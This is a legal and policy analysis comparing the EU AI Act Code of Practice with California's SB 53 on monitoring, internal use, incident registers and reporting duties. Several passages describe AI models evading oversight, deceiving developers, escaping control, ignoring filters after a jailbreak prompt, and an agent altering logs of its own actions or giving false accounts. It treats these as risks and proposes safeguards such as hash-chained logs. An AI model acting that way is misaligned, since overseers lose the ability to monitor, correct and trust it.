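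The risk summaries go well beyond California's minimum. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It explains how experts scored the model and where it performed badly. It also discloses that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's low rating for risks from automated AI research.

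Outsiders can compare companies using their public cards, but not their confidential Model Reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the previous model's card with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess their transparency and verifiability.

The card also contains much of the evaluation detail that the Code requires, including scoring rules, human baselines and the model version used in particular tests. But it would not serve as a Model Report. Its table of contents has no section on the attackers the company's security must withstand, development plans for the next six months, or random samples from each evaluation. The introduction describes the architecture only as a large language model. Part of the argument about risk is in a separate Risk Report, which covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July and which the company published in redacted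 form in August. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted reasoning for the new model, and Anthropic may well have supplied it in confidence.

One result in the card matters only for the European document, because SB 53 does not cover manipulation and so did not require Anthropic to report it. In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between capable models and used simulated people as targets. In a Model Report, Anthropic would have to justify why the risk was acceptable despite the inconclusive test and describe the safety margin it applied.

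## Monitoring and retesting after release and during internal use

A company justifies a model's release with the evidence it has at the time, but new tools, new uses or newly discovered attacks can later undermine that evidence. Signatories of the Code must therefore monitor a model for as long as it is on the market, run lighter tests at times they choose in advance, and repeat the full assessment when something important changes. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to monitor or retest a released model, but it goes further than the Code in one respect, by requiring large developers to report regularly to the state on the risks of using their own models internally.

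### What "continuously" means in the Code

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code, which requires signatories to assess and mitigate risks "continuously", breaks this work down into several tasks:

- Run lighter evaluations at trigger points.
- Monitor the model after release.
- Take account of information about serious incidents.
- Widen or deepen the assessment, or repeat it in full, if the results call for it.
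- Adjust the safeguards accordingly.

A company can define its trigger points by user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce its answers) or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as which tools it can use), as well as by dates, training compute and stages of development. It might decide to test every three months, each time training compute doubles, and before it gives the model a new tool. If it starts counting at 10^25 operations and training ends at 1.2 × 10^26, the doubling rule leads to three tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25.

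The lighter tests are meant to show whether the company needs to look more closely. The Code does not fix a score that requires a closer look, so the company has to set one.

Measure 1.2 requires periodic and event-driven testing. It does not require uninterrupted red-teaming, in which testers would attack the model all the time. An automated set of questions about virology, with no attacker involved, would qualify as a lighter test.

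A stricter reading has some support in the Code's recitals, which stress "the importance of continuously assessing" whether safeguards work and call for an interpretation that serves the Code's purpose. If attackers publish new jailbreaks every week, a company that checks its filters twice a year could hardly claim to assess them continuously. But a company could meet even the stricter reading with testing in response to events, by watching for new attacks and testing its filters against each important one.

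### Monitoring a model on the market

Post-market monitoring runs from the day a model goes on the market until the company withdraws it. It is mainly meant to show whether a risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for their forecasts of when a model will reach a higher risk tier.

The Code lists eleven example methods. Some rely on reports from people, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The company can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of misuse, or analyse records of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Other methods include monitoring model reasoning that the company hides from users, supporting academic research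 and recording breaches of its usage rules.

Signatories must consider these methods, but no single one is compulsory. A company that offers its own products based on the model, such as a chatbot, must include those products in its monitoring. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it has to rely more on public sources and on reports from others.

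A company that only checks logs may miss rare but serious misuse. Suppose its model gives real help with a cyberattack in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, and the company would need to sample about 3 million for a 95% chance. Automated filters that flag suspicious conversations can improve the odds, but only for the kinds of misuse they can detect. Reports from outside the company help to identify misuse that the filters miss.

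### Outside evaluators after release

Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. The evaluators get the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, its chain of thought if there is one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They can provide access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights.

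A version with few safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked, so the company may choose fewer evaluators for it and impose tighter security. The duty does not apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for the same risk.

These evaluators have more independence than the ones a company hires before launch. The company may use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not sue them, cut off their access or otherwise retaliate over their tests or publications, provided they follow certain rules. For instance, they must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to make threats.

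The company can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days after learning of it. If an evaluator reports a flaw on Monday, 6 September 2027, the company usually has until 18 October to fix it before the evaluator may publish. It can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate or require them to test at any particular time. Their access therefore allows outside red-teaming throughout a model's life but does not guarantee it. SB 53 has no equivalent, so in California the company decides whether outsiders have any role after release.

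### When the Model Report needs an update

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially weakened. The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed in the report has occurred | Someone publishes a reliable way around the request filters |
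| The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances change materially | The company adds a tool, trains the model further or lets it use more computing power per answer |
| The model's use, or the systems it is part of, change materially | Customers start using it to run power stations |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | A competitor's comparable model takes part in a cyberattack |
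| The earlier assessment turns out to be materially inaccurate, or test methods improve materially | A new method reveals an ability that the original tests missed |

Under the fourth ground, an incident at one company can give another company reason to check whether its own justification still holds. For example, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a signatory with a similar model had reason to recheck its justification.

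The company must finish the reassessment and update the report before making a deliberate change. If the cause of a change is outside its control, such as a newly published jailbreak, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it to do both. Meanwhile, the model may stay on the market only if the risks remain acceptable. Otherwise the company must restrict or withdraw it.

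The six-monthly update for a signatory's most capable models involves more than editing a document, because Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever the six-month rule applies, although the company can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The Code allows three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
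- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company identified.

The first exception will rarely help a company that keeps adding tools to its model. The second suits companies that release models in quick succession. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable by the time its six-month update is due, and the company would do most of its assessment when it releases new models.

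### What California requires after release

The California Legislature set two recurring duties that could affect a released model: a yearly review of the framework and a transparency report for a substantially modified version. For the first, the statute requires only the review, although the Carnegie Endowment describes it as a duty to update the framework every year.

Neither duty requires a new test. The review covers the framework document, so a company could complete it without running a model. The transparency report summarises assessments conducted under the framework, so the framework determines whether a modified model needs any assessments.

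The framework also determines what counts as a substantial modification. Suppose one company defines it as "a new version that we have retrained and that scores at least 10% higher on our risk tests", while another includes "any new tool that lets the model act outside the chat window". If both give their models control of a web browser without retraining them, only the second company has to publish a new report. The first might still face a claim that its definition was a sham, but the statute sets no minimum definition for a court to apply.

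Some monitoring is hard to avoid in practice, because a company's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. The company must then do the monitoring it promises, such as reviewing flagged conversations every day. But it may promise only to investigate complaints. Because the duty to report an incident begins when the company discovers it, a company that monitors less carefully may have fewer incidents to report.

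OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. On 21 August 2026 it proposed that SB 53 should cover frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would not have required general monitoring like the Code's, and it apparently would not have covered a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed.

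### Internal use

Companies often use their models before the public can. Pistillo notes that Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Staff may use such a model for legal or personnel work, but researchers worry most about its use in developing more capable models. They fear that people would understand and control less of that process as models did more of it. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards than the public ones.

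California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use and to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. The statute does not define "extensively." The term probably covers giving a model to the whole research department but not a trial by five engineers.

The developer must send Cal OES summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for these summaries and incident reports.

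The Code covers internal use less explicitly. Its glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the ban on proceeding when risks are unacceptable also covers the company's own use. The lighter tests at trigger points apply before release as well as after it. The Code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Pistillo says only that the Code "hints at" internal deployment, which is fair because it has no separate rules on the subject. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act applies at all to a purely internal model.

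The two regimes differ most clearly in what the regulator receives. Suppose a company spends six months using a new model to write training code, and then releases the model. On the default schedule, Cal OES would receive two summaries of the company's assessments in that time, if it had made any. The AI Office would already have the company's notification and framework, but the Model Report would not be due until release. That report would have to describe how the company had used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If the company never released the model, the Code would not require a Model Report.

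California therefore gets earlier and more regular information, but only the Code itself requires a company to stop internal use or add safeguards if it finds the risk of that use unacceptable.

Another weakness of the Californian duty is that it applies to "any assessment" but sets no minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this type of reporting duty rewards companies for skipping risk assessments or doing them less rigorously. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to follow a framework that covers internal use, so one that made no assessments would probably be in breach. But a developer that promised a brief yearly assessment could comply and have little to summarise for most of the year.

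Arnold and Llerena nevertheless favour periodic reports on models that are not public. They cite METR and other evaluation organisations, which argue that such reports save time and relieve the pressure to rush assessments before a launch. But if a model began evading oversight on the first day of a quarter, Cal OES might not learn of it until the quarterly summary three months later, unless the event also counted as a critical safety incident.

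It is also unclear how much the state can use the summaries it receives. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not expressly require it to review the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The section on reporting, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries.

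Keeping the summaries secret protects trade secrets and may encourage candour. Arnold and Llerena object that information about internal use is among the most relevant to national security and is of little value if it stays in one state agency. Ziosi and co-authors argue that California must respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Lawmakers may never see the summaries, although they are the state's most obvious source of early evidence of such automation.

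### What is known about compliance

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report, but they cannot see its internal-use summaries. SB 53 does not even require Cal OES to disclose how many summaries it has received. The office's annual public report, due from January 2027, covers only critical safety incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance".

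Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, made a similar complaint seven months after SB 53 took effect. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, she also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's incident-reporting thresholds when it passed.

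These remarks show that the chair of a committee responsible for overseeing the law could not tell whether any company had broken it, but they are not evidence that one did. An absence of incident reports is similarly ambiguous because it could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that they failed to report them.

The Assembly held another oversight hearing on 27 October, this one on the results of SB 53. Lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about models that had escaped their developers' control. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature returned.

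The public knows equally little about compliance with the Code's monitoring rules, because Model Reports and their updates are confidential. Under the Code, however, the AI Office receives the detailed reasoning and, since August 2026, has been able to use formal powers to check it.

### Twelve months after a launch

Suppose the model launched on Tuesday, 1 June 2027 is the one that solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks. The company treated that score as 52 and placed the model in its second risk tier. The framework change of 18 May added a third tier, starting at 80, which the model has not reached. The company has chosen to run lighter tests every three months and before adding any tool. It plans an upgrade for November that will let the model operate a computer by itself.

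| Date | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Start post-market monitoring and give outside evaluators access | No express duty to monitor |
| 30 June | Nothing to file | Send Cal OES a summary on internal use |
| 1 September | Run the lighter tests, including on a version with the new tool | Only what the framework promises |
| 6 September | Let staff use the new version only if the risk is acceptable | Follow the framework's review process before extensive internal use |
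| 30 September | Nothing to file | Send the second summary, including any assessment of the new version |
| 11 October to 5 November | Repeat the full assessment, with outside evaluators | Only what the framework promises |
| 12 November | Approve the updated Model Report | Nothing to file |
| 15 November | Release the upgrade | Publish a transparency report if the framework treats the upgrade as substantial |
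| 19 November | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report | Nothing to file |
| 1 December | Run the lighter tests | Only what the framework promises |
| 31 December | Nothing to file | Send the third summary |
| 1 March 2028 | Run the lighter tests | Only what the framework promises |
| 31 March | Nothing to file | Send the fourth summary |
| 18 May | Assess the framework early, to serve both laws | Finish the yearly review, if the last one ended on 18 May 2027 |
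| 19 May | Provide the next Model Report update, unless an exception applies | Nothing to file |
| 1 June | Last day for the yearly framework assessment; run the lighter tests | Only what the framework promises |

In the September test, the version with the new tool solves 64 of the 100 tasks. Adding the 10-point safety margin gives 74, which is still in the second tier but much closer to the third. The sampling error is about 9 points, nearly the whole margin. The company also designed its filters for a model that answered questions and has no evidence that they work on one that clicks through websites. Both problems weaken the original justification, so the company must complete a full reassessment before releasing the upgrade to customers.

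The October dates allow 20 business days for testing, which is the Code's example of an adequate period, and another week to decide. If the evaluators found a serious flaw on 5 November, the company would probably have to postpone the upgrade.

The updated report also restarts the six-month period. Without the upgrade, an update would have been due by 1 December. If the company delivers the updated report on 19 November, the next update is due by 19 May 2028. The company could skip that update if nothing relevant had changed since November, or if it planned to release a more capable model by early June.

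The Californian column includes the lighter tests only because the company might promise them in its published framework. If the company publishes one framework for both laws and includes its three-monthly tests, missing the 1 December test could violate SB 53, even though the full assessment a few weeks earlier had made that test largely redundant. The company can avoid this by stating in the framework that a full assessment replaces the next scheduled test.

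An unexpected discovery would change the schedule. Suppose an outside evaluator reports on 10 January 2028 that a simple prompt makes the model ignore its filters while using the computer. The company would have to test the finding and decide whether the risk was still acceptable, and it might have to switch off the tool while it worked on a fix. It would then update the Model Report within a reasonable time. In California, its duties would depend on its framework, on whether the discovery revealed a critical safety incident, and on whether its earlier public statements about the filters were still accurate enough to repeat.

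## Keeping risk and incident records

The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to document adversarial tests and record information about serious incidents. California's SB 53 has no general duty to log risks or incidents, but a large developer would find it hard to meet its other duties without records. Neither law requires a running log of every risk, though signatories of the Code must document most of what one would contain.

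### What the EU rules require

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents, so a provider that reported every serious incident but kept no records would still be in breach.

The article does not make clear whether record-keeping must begin before an incident. Recital 115, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, suggests that it need not. Under the recital, a provider whose model causes a serious incident should "without undue delay keep track of the incident". On that wording, a company could wait to start its records until it learned of the harm.

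By contrast, a recital in the European Commission's Code says that companies cannot track incidents only in retrospect, because the information is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they find out. Suppose a company deletes all conversations after 30 days, and the police tell it that a criminal used its model to attack a hospital 45 days after the conversations took place. The company can record the attack, but it no longer has the prompts and answers that would explain why its filters failed.

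Because neither recital is binding, a company outside the Code could cite recital 115 to argue that it need not keep anything in advance. But it would still have to persuade the Commission that it can keep track of serious incidents while routinely destroying the evidence of them.

Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources: police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident. Measure 9.2 lists nine items to record and report for each serious incident, while SB 53 lists four to include in a report to Cal OES.

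| Measure 9.2 of the Code | Closest item in a Cal OES report |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or the best approximation | Date of the incident |
| 2. The harm, and the victim or affected group | Part of a "short and plain statement" |
| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident | Part of the same statement |
| 4. The model involved | None |
| 5. Available material on the model's involvement | None |
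| 6. What the company has done or will do | None |
| 7. What it recommends that the authorities do | None |
| 8. Root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | None |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | None |
| No equivalent | Why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident |
| No equivalent | Whether it was associated with internal use |

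The first seven items go into the initial report to the AI Office, and the last two can follow. The company reports to the best of its knowledge, in as much detail as the incident's severity warrants, and states what information is still missing. This matters most for developers of open-weight models, who may never see the prompts that led to an incident.

Under the ninth item, the record includes near misses, although the Code does not require a separate report for each one. Signatories must also consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. Failed attempts can give early warning. If a company's filters stop 95% of serious attempts, and the attempts are independent, an average of 19 will fail before the first succeeds. But the Code defines a near miss only as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened, and it sets no minimum severity. Counting every refused question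 about explosives would make the useful cases hard to find, so a company needs its own threshold. One option is to record an attempt only if it got past at least one safeguard.

Measure 10.1 covers records that a signatory must keep whether or not an incident occurs. The signatory must have detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. It must also keep track of its main processes and decisions on systemic risk and, if it relies on a particular method to show compliance, its reasons for choosing that method. It may store this material in different places until the AI Office asks for it.

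Outsiders know little about how companies keep risk and incident records. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public information on serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have had internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had AI-specific incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, but the published part of its answer does not describe what it records.

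### The Commission's incident template

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information that the Code's commitment on serious incidents requires, so they cover the dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response, recommendations, root cause and related patterns. Companies that haven't signed the Code can also use the template, since it is meant to help companies demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued it in PDF and Word and said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

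The template is a poor model for a company's internal register because it records what the company tells the regulator, not how the company reached its decision to report. It may also lack a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a clear field for this, which implies that the template has none.

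A separate draft template for high-risk AI systems, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have that field. It also asks for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date the company became aware that the incident was reportable. Those reports go to national market surveillance authorities under Article 73, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains, so a model developer should not send the form to the AI Office. It is still worth the developer recording these dates separately in its own register.

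### Why California makes records necessary

Several duties that the California Legislature set in SB 53 are hard to meet, or to defend in court, without records:

- A company cannot summarise a risk assessment for the public or Cal OES unless it kept the results.
- A large developer accused of breaking its framework needs to show that it ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised.
- The exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable depends on what the company knew when it made them.
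- A large developer must send a monthly update to any employee who reports a danger through its anonymous channel, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. It needs a file on each case to do either.

If a company promises an incident log in its framework, it is legally required to keep one. A promise to log events that a named team has confirmed as incidents or near misses is safer than a promise to log "every safety-relevant event".

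### Risk registers, incident logs and event logs

People often use "risk logging" for three different kinds of record, each with its own legal basis.

| | Risk register | Incident log | Automatic event logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Each risk, its estimated level, the safeguards and the person responsible | Each incident or near miss and the company's response | Technical events while an AI system runs |
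| Author | Staff | Staff | Software |
| Example | "Cyber offence: second tier, margin of 10" | "8 January: attack on a hospital" | "14:02:11: search started" |
| Basis in EU law | Not required by name, but the Code requires similar content in the framework and Model Report | Article 55(1)(c), for serious incidents | Articles 12 and 19, for high-risk systems |
| Basis in SB 53 | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | None |

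The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by the police, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

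These two articles are among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Steptoe describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it would not apply to Article 55, which is in Chapter V. A company that hears that the EU has delayed its logging rules could wrongly conclude that it does not yet need to keep incident records for its models.

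Some developers will need all three kinds of record. A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model will probably be the provider of a high-risk system, and will need event logs for the tool from 2 December 2027. It already has to document serious incidents involving the model. The event logs may supply evidence about those incidents, but the developer still has to investigate and document them.

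### How long to keep each record

| Record | Source of the rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the model, its integration, evaluations and safety mitigations | Measure 10.1 of the Code | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Information on serious incidents | Measure 9.4 of the Code | 5 years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| Information removed from a published framework or transparency report | SB 53 | 5 years |
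| Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Article 19 of the AI Act | 6 months |

A company that put its model on the market on 1 June 2027 must keep the model's documentation until at least 1 June 2037. If an incident happened on 8 January 2028 and the company finished its root cause analysis on 20 March 2028, it must keep that analysis until 20 March 2033. Keeping the whole incident file until that date is simplest, as long as data protection law allows it.

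California's five-year retention period applies only to redacted information, so a company that publishes its documents in full has no retention duty under SB 53. The statute does not specify when the five years begin. The date of publication is the natural starting point, but a cautious company would restart the period whenever it republished the document with the same redaction.

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records of every revision, for as long as the model was available plus five years. SB 53 has no such rule for a framework published without redactions, and it does not expressly require a company to keep superseded versions. A company should keep them anyway, because a dispute over a release will depend on the version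 in force on the release date.

### One register for both laws

A company can use one register for both laws if each entry contains a single account of the facts and a separate decision under each law. The register should cover near misses and suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, because the company has to record an event before it can know whether to report it.

The sample entry below continues the example in which, on 10 January 2028, an outside evaluator reports a prompt that makes the model ignore its filters while using a computer. The company searches its stored conversations for the prompt and finds on 12 January that a customer had already used it to break into a hospital's booking system.

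| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | 2028-003, open, initial report in preparation |
| Date of incident | 8 January 2028, 21:10 to 23:40 UTC |
| Date the weakness came to light | 10 January, from an outside evaluator |
| Date of awareness | 12 January, 15:20 UTC, when an analyst linked the model to the attack |
| Model version | November 2027 upgrade, computer tool on, filter version 4.2 |
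| Internal or external use | External, through a customer's API account |
| Harm and people affected | Attacker copied about 12,000 appointment records from one EU hospital; bookings offline for six hours; no known injury |
| Chain of events | Customer disabled the filters with the prompt, then directed the model to find and exploit a flaw in the booking software |
| Evidence | Conversation and tool records (restricted file A); hospital's server logs (requested, not yet received) |
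| Root cause | Not yet known; the filters may not read text that appears on the screen |
| Related near misses | Two failed attempts with the same prompt, on 3 and 5 January |
| Response | Tool switched off and account suspended on 12 January; hospital informed |
| Recommendation to authorities | Warn other hospitals that use the same software |
| Decision under the AI Act | Report as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model; initial report due by 17 January |
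| Decision under SB 53 | Do not report: no death or injury, damage far below $1 billion, a person directed the attack, and no sign that the model deceived the company |
| Reconsider if | Evidence emerges that the model acted against its user's instructions or that someone was injured |
| Decided by | Head of incident response and chief risk officer, 13 January |
| Follow-up | Reassess the risk, update the Model Report and check public statements about the filters |

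The entry records separately when the attack happened, when the weakness was discovered and when the company became aware that its model was involved, because reporting deadlines run from awareness or discovery, not from the attack. It should also identify who first knew, in case a regulator argues that the company was aware before its managers were.

A decision not to report an incident needs written reasons at least as much as a decision to report one. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the Cal OES portal, so the state may hear from a hospital, for example, about an incident the company did not report. A dated explanation would then show that the company considered the question at the time. Measure 10.1 probably requires signatories to keep a record of this kind anyway, since it covers key decisions about systemic risk.

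### Personal data in prompts and outputs

Conversations with a model can contain names, medical details and other people's messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. A company would find it very hard to justify storing every conversation for ten years in case one becomes evidence.

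The Code accommodates data protection law in several places. It suggests "privacy-preserving logging", allows redactions in incident reports where other EU law requires them, and makes its five-year retention period subject to such law. None of these provisions specifies how long a company may keep an ordinary conversation.

A sensible arrangement is for the company to delete most conversations after a short period but keep technical data for longer, such as the time, model version, tools used and filter results, with a code in place of the customer's name. It keeps the full text only of conversations that a filter or an analyst flags. The register refers to a restricted file, as the sample entry does, so that people who need to know about the incident do not automatically see the patients' records. The company will still lose any conversation not flagged in time.

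The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data such as health data and political opinions. The European Union's Omnibus allows developers of AI models to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. That permission does not cover investigating cyberattacks, so the company needs another legal ground under the GDPR to keep sensitive data in an incident file.

A signatory that records all use of its model by default could also break the Code's rule against storing outside evaluators' pre-release tests without permission. It should exclude the evaluators' accounts from its ordinary logs or agree in the contract what it may keep.

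### Logs that a model could alter

An AI agent with access to a company's computers might be able to change the records of its own actions. The Code's listed measures against insider threats include isolating models and checking training data for tampering, but none specifically protects logs. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address models that get around oversight, and editing a log would be an obvious way to do so.

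The first protection is to store logs on a system that the model cannot change. A company can also make alterations detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. Each entry's hash includes the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

H is the function that produces the code. If a model changed entry 5, the stored hash of entry 5 would no longer match its text. The model could correct that hash, but then entry 6's hash would not match, and so on to the end of the log. A model able to rewrite the entire log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. With hourly copies, a model could change at most the last hour's entries without detection.

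Hashes do not reveal events that never reached the log, so the company needs a second record made outside the model's environment. If a firewall recorded 212 outgoing connections and the agent's log shows 209, someone should look for the missing three. Investigators should not treat a model's explanation of its actions as fact, since a model that can alter a log might also give a false account.

### Privilege and the fear of candid records

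Employees may hesitate to write "we knew the filter was weak" in a document a regulator could read. The Code's recitals offer some reassurance by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this with GDPR data breach notifications, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

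The recital does not bind California courts or prevent anyone from using the facts in a report as evidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that does not settle whether the Attorney General or a private opponent in a lawsuit could obtain the company's own copy.

Legal privilege offers only partial protection, and neither SB 53 nor the Code mentions it. In the United States, it generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email about a failed filter does not make the failure secret. Protection may be weaker in the EU, where courts have refused in competition cases to extend privilege to communications with in-house lawyers. The Commission might take the same position under the AI Act.

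A company should keep the factual register separate from legal advice about it. The register would contain the events, the evidence and brief reasons for each reporting decision, and the lawyers' analysis of possible liability would go in a different document. A company that claimed privilege over the entire register would have trouble using it to show regulators that it had complied.

Records can be used as evidence against a company, but having none is usually worse. In the EU, failing to document a serious incident is itself a breach. In California, a company without records would struggle to prove that a mistaken statement was reasonable at the time. Staff can reduce the danger by separating what they observed from what they suspect. "The filter missed 14 of 200 test prompts on 3 December" is more useful, and easier to defend, than "the filter is hopeless". If an entry turns out to be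 wrong, they should add a dated correction and leave the original in place.

A company also has to pause its normal deletion schedules when it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, because American courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence. In the hospital example, the company should suspend the automatic deletion of related conversations on 12 January, before it decides whether either law requires a report.

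## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, and by when

After recording an incident, a company must decide separately under each law whether to report it. The EU requires a report even for a single death that a model indirectly caused. California generally requires a report only for an injury with a particular cause or for harm on a catastrophic scale, although a developer must also report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody was harmed. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, so a company often has to decide before it fully understands what happened.

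### The two definitions

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
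- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. Measure 9.3 of the Code connects the two by requiring a signatory to report when its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly. A signatory must also report if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof.

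SB 53 has a closed list of four kinds of critical safety incident. They appear as follows in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws:

- Compromised weights: someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
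- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California, a single bodily injury is enough to make an incident involving compromised weights or loss of control reportable, and the statute does not require the injury to be serious. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. California has no equivalent of the EU's fundamental rights category, so if a model led employers to discriminate against thousands of job applicants, that could be a serious incident in the EU without being reportable in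 California.

### Whether a cybersecurity breach is enough in the EU

The European Commission's Code lists one reportable event that is missing from the Act's definition of "serious incident". Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself. But under the Code, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident".

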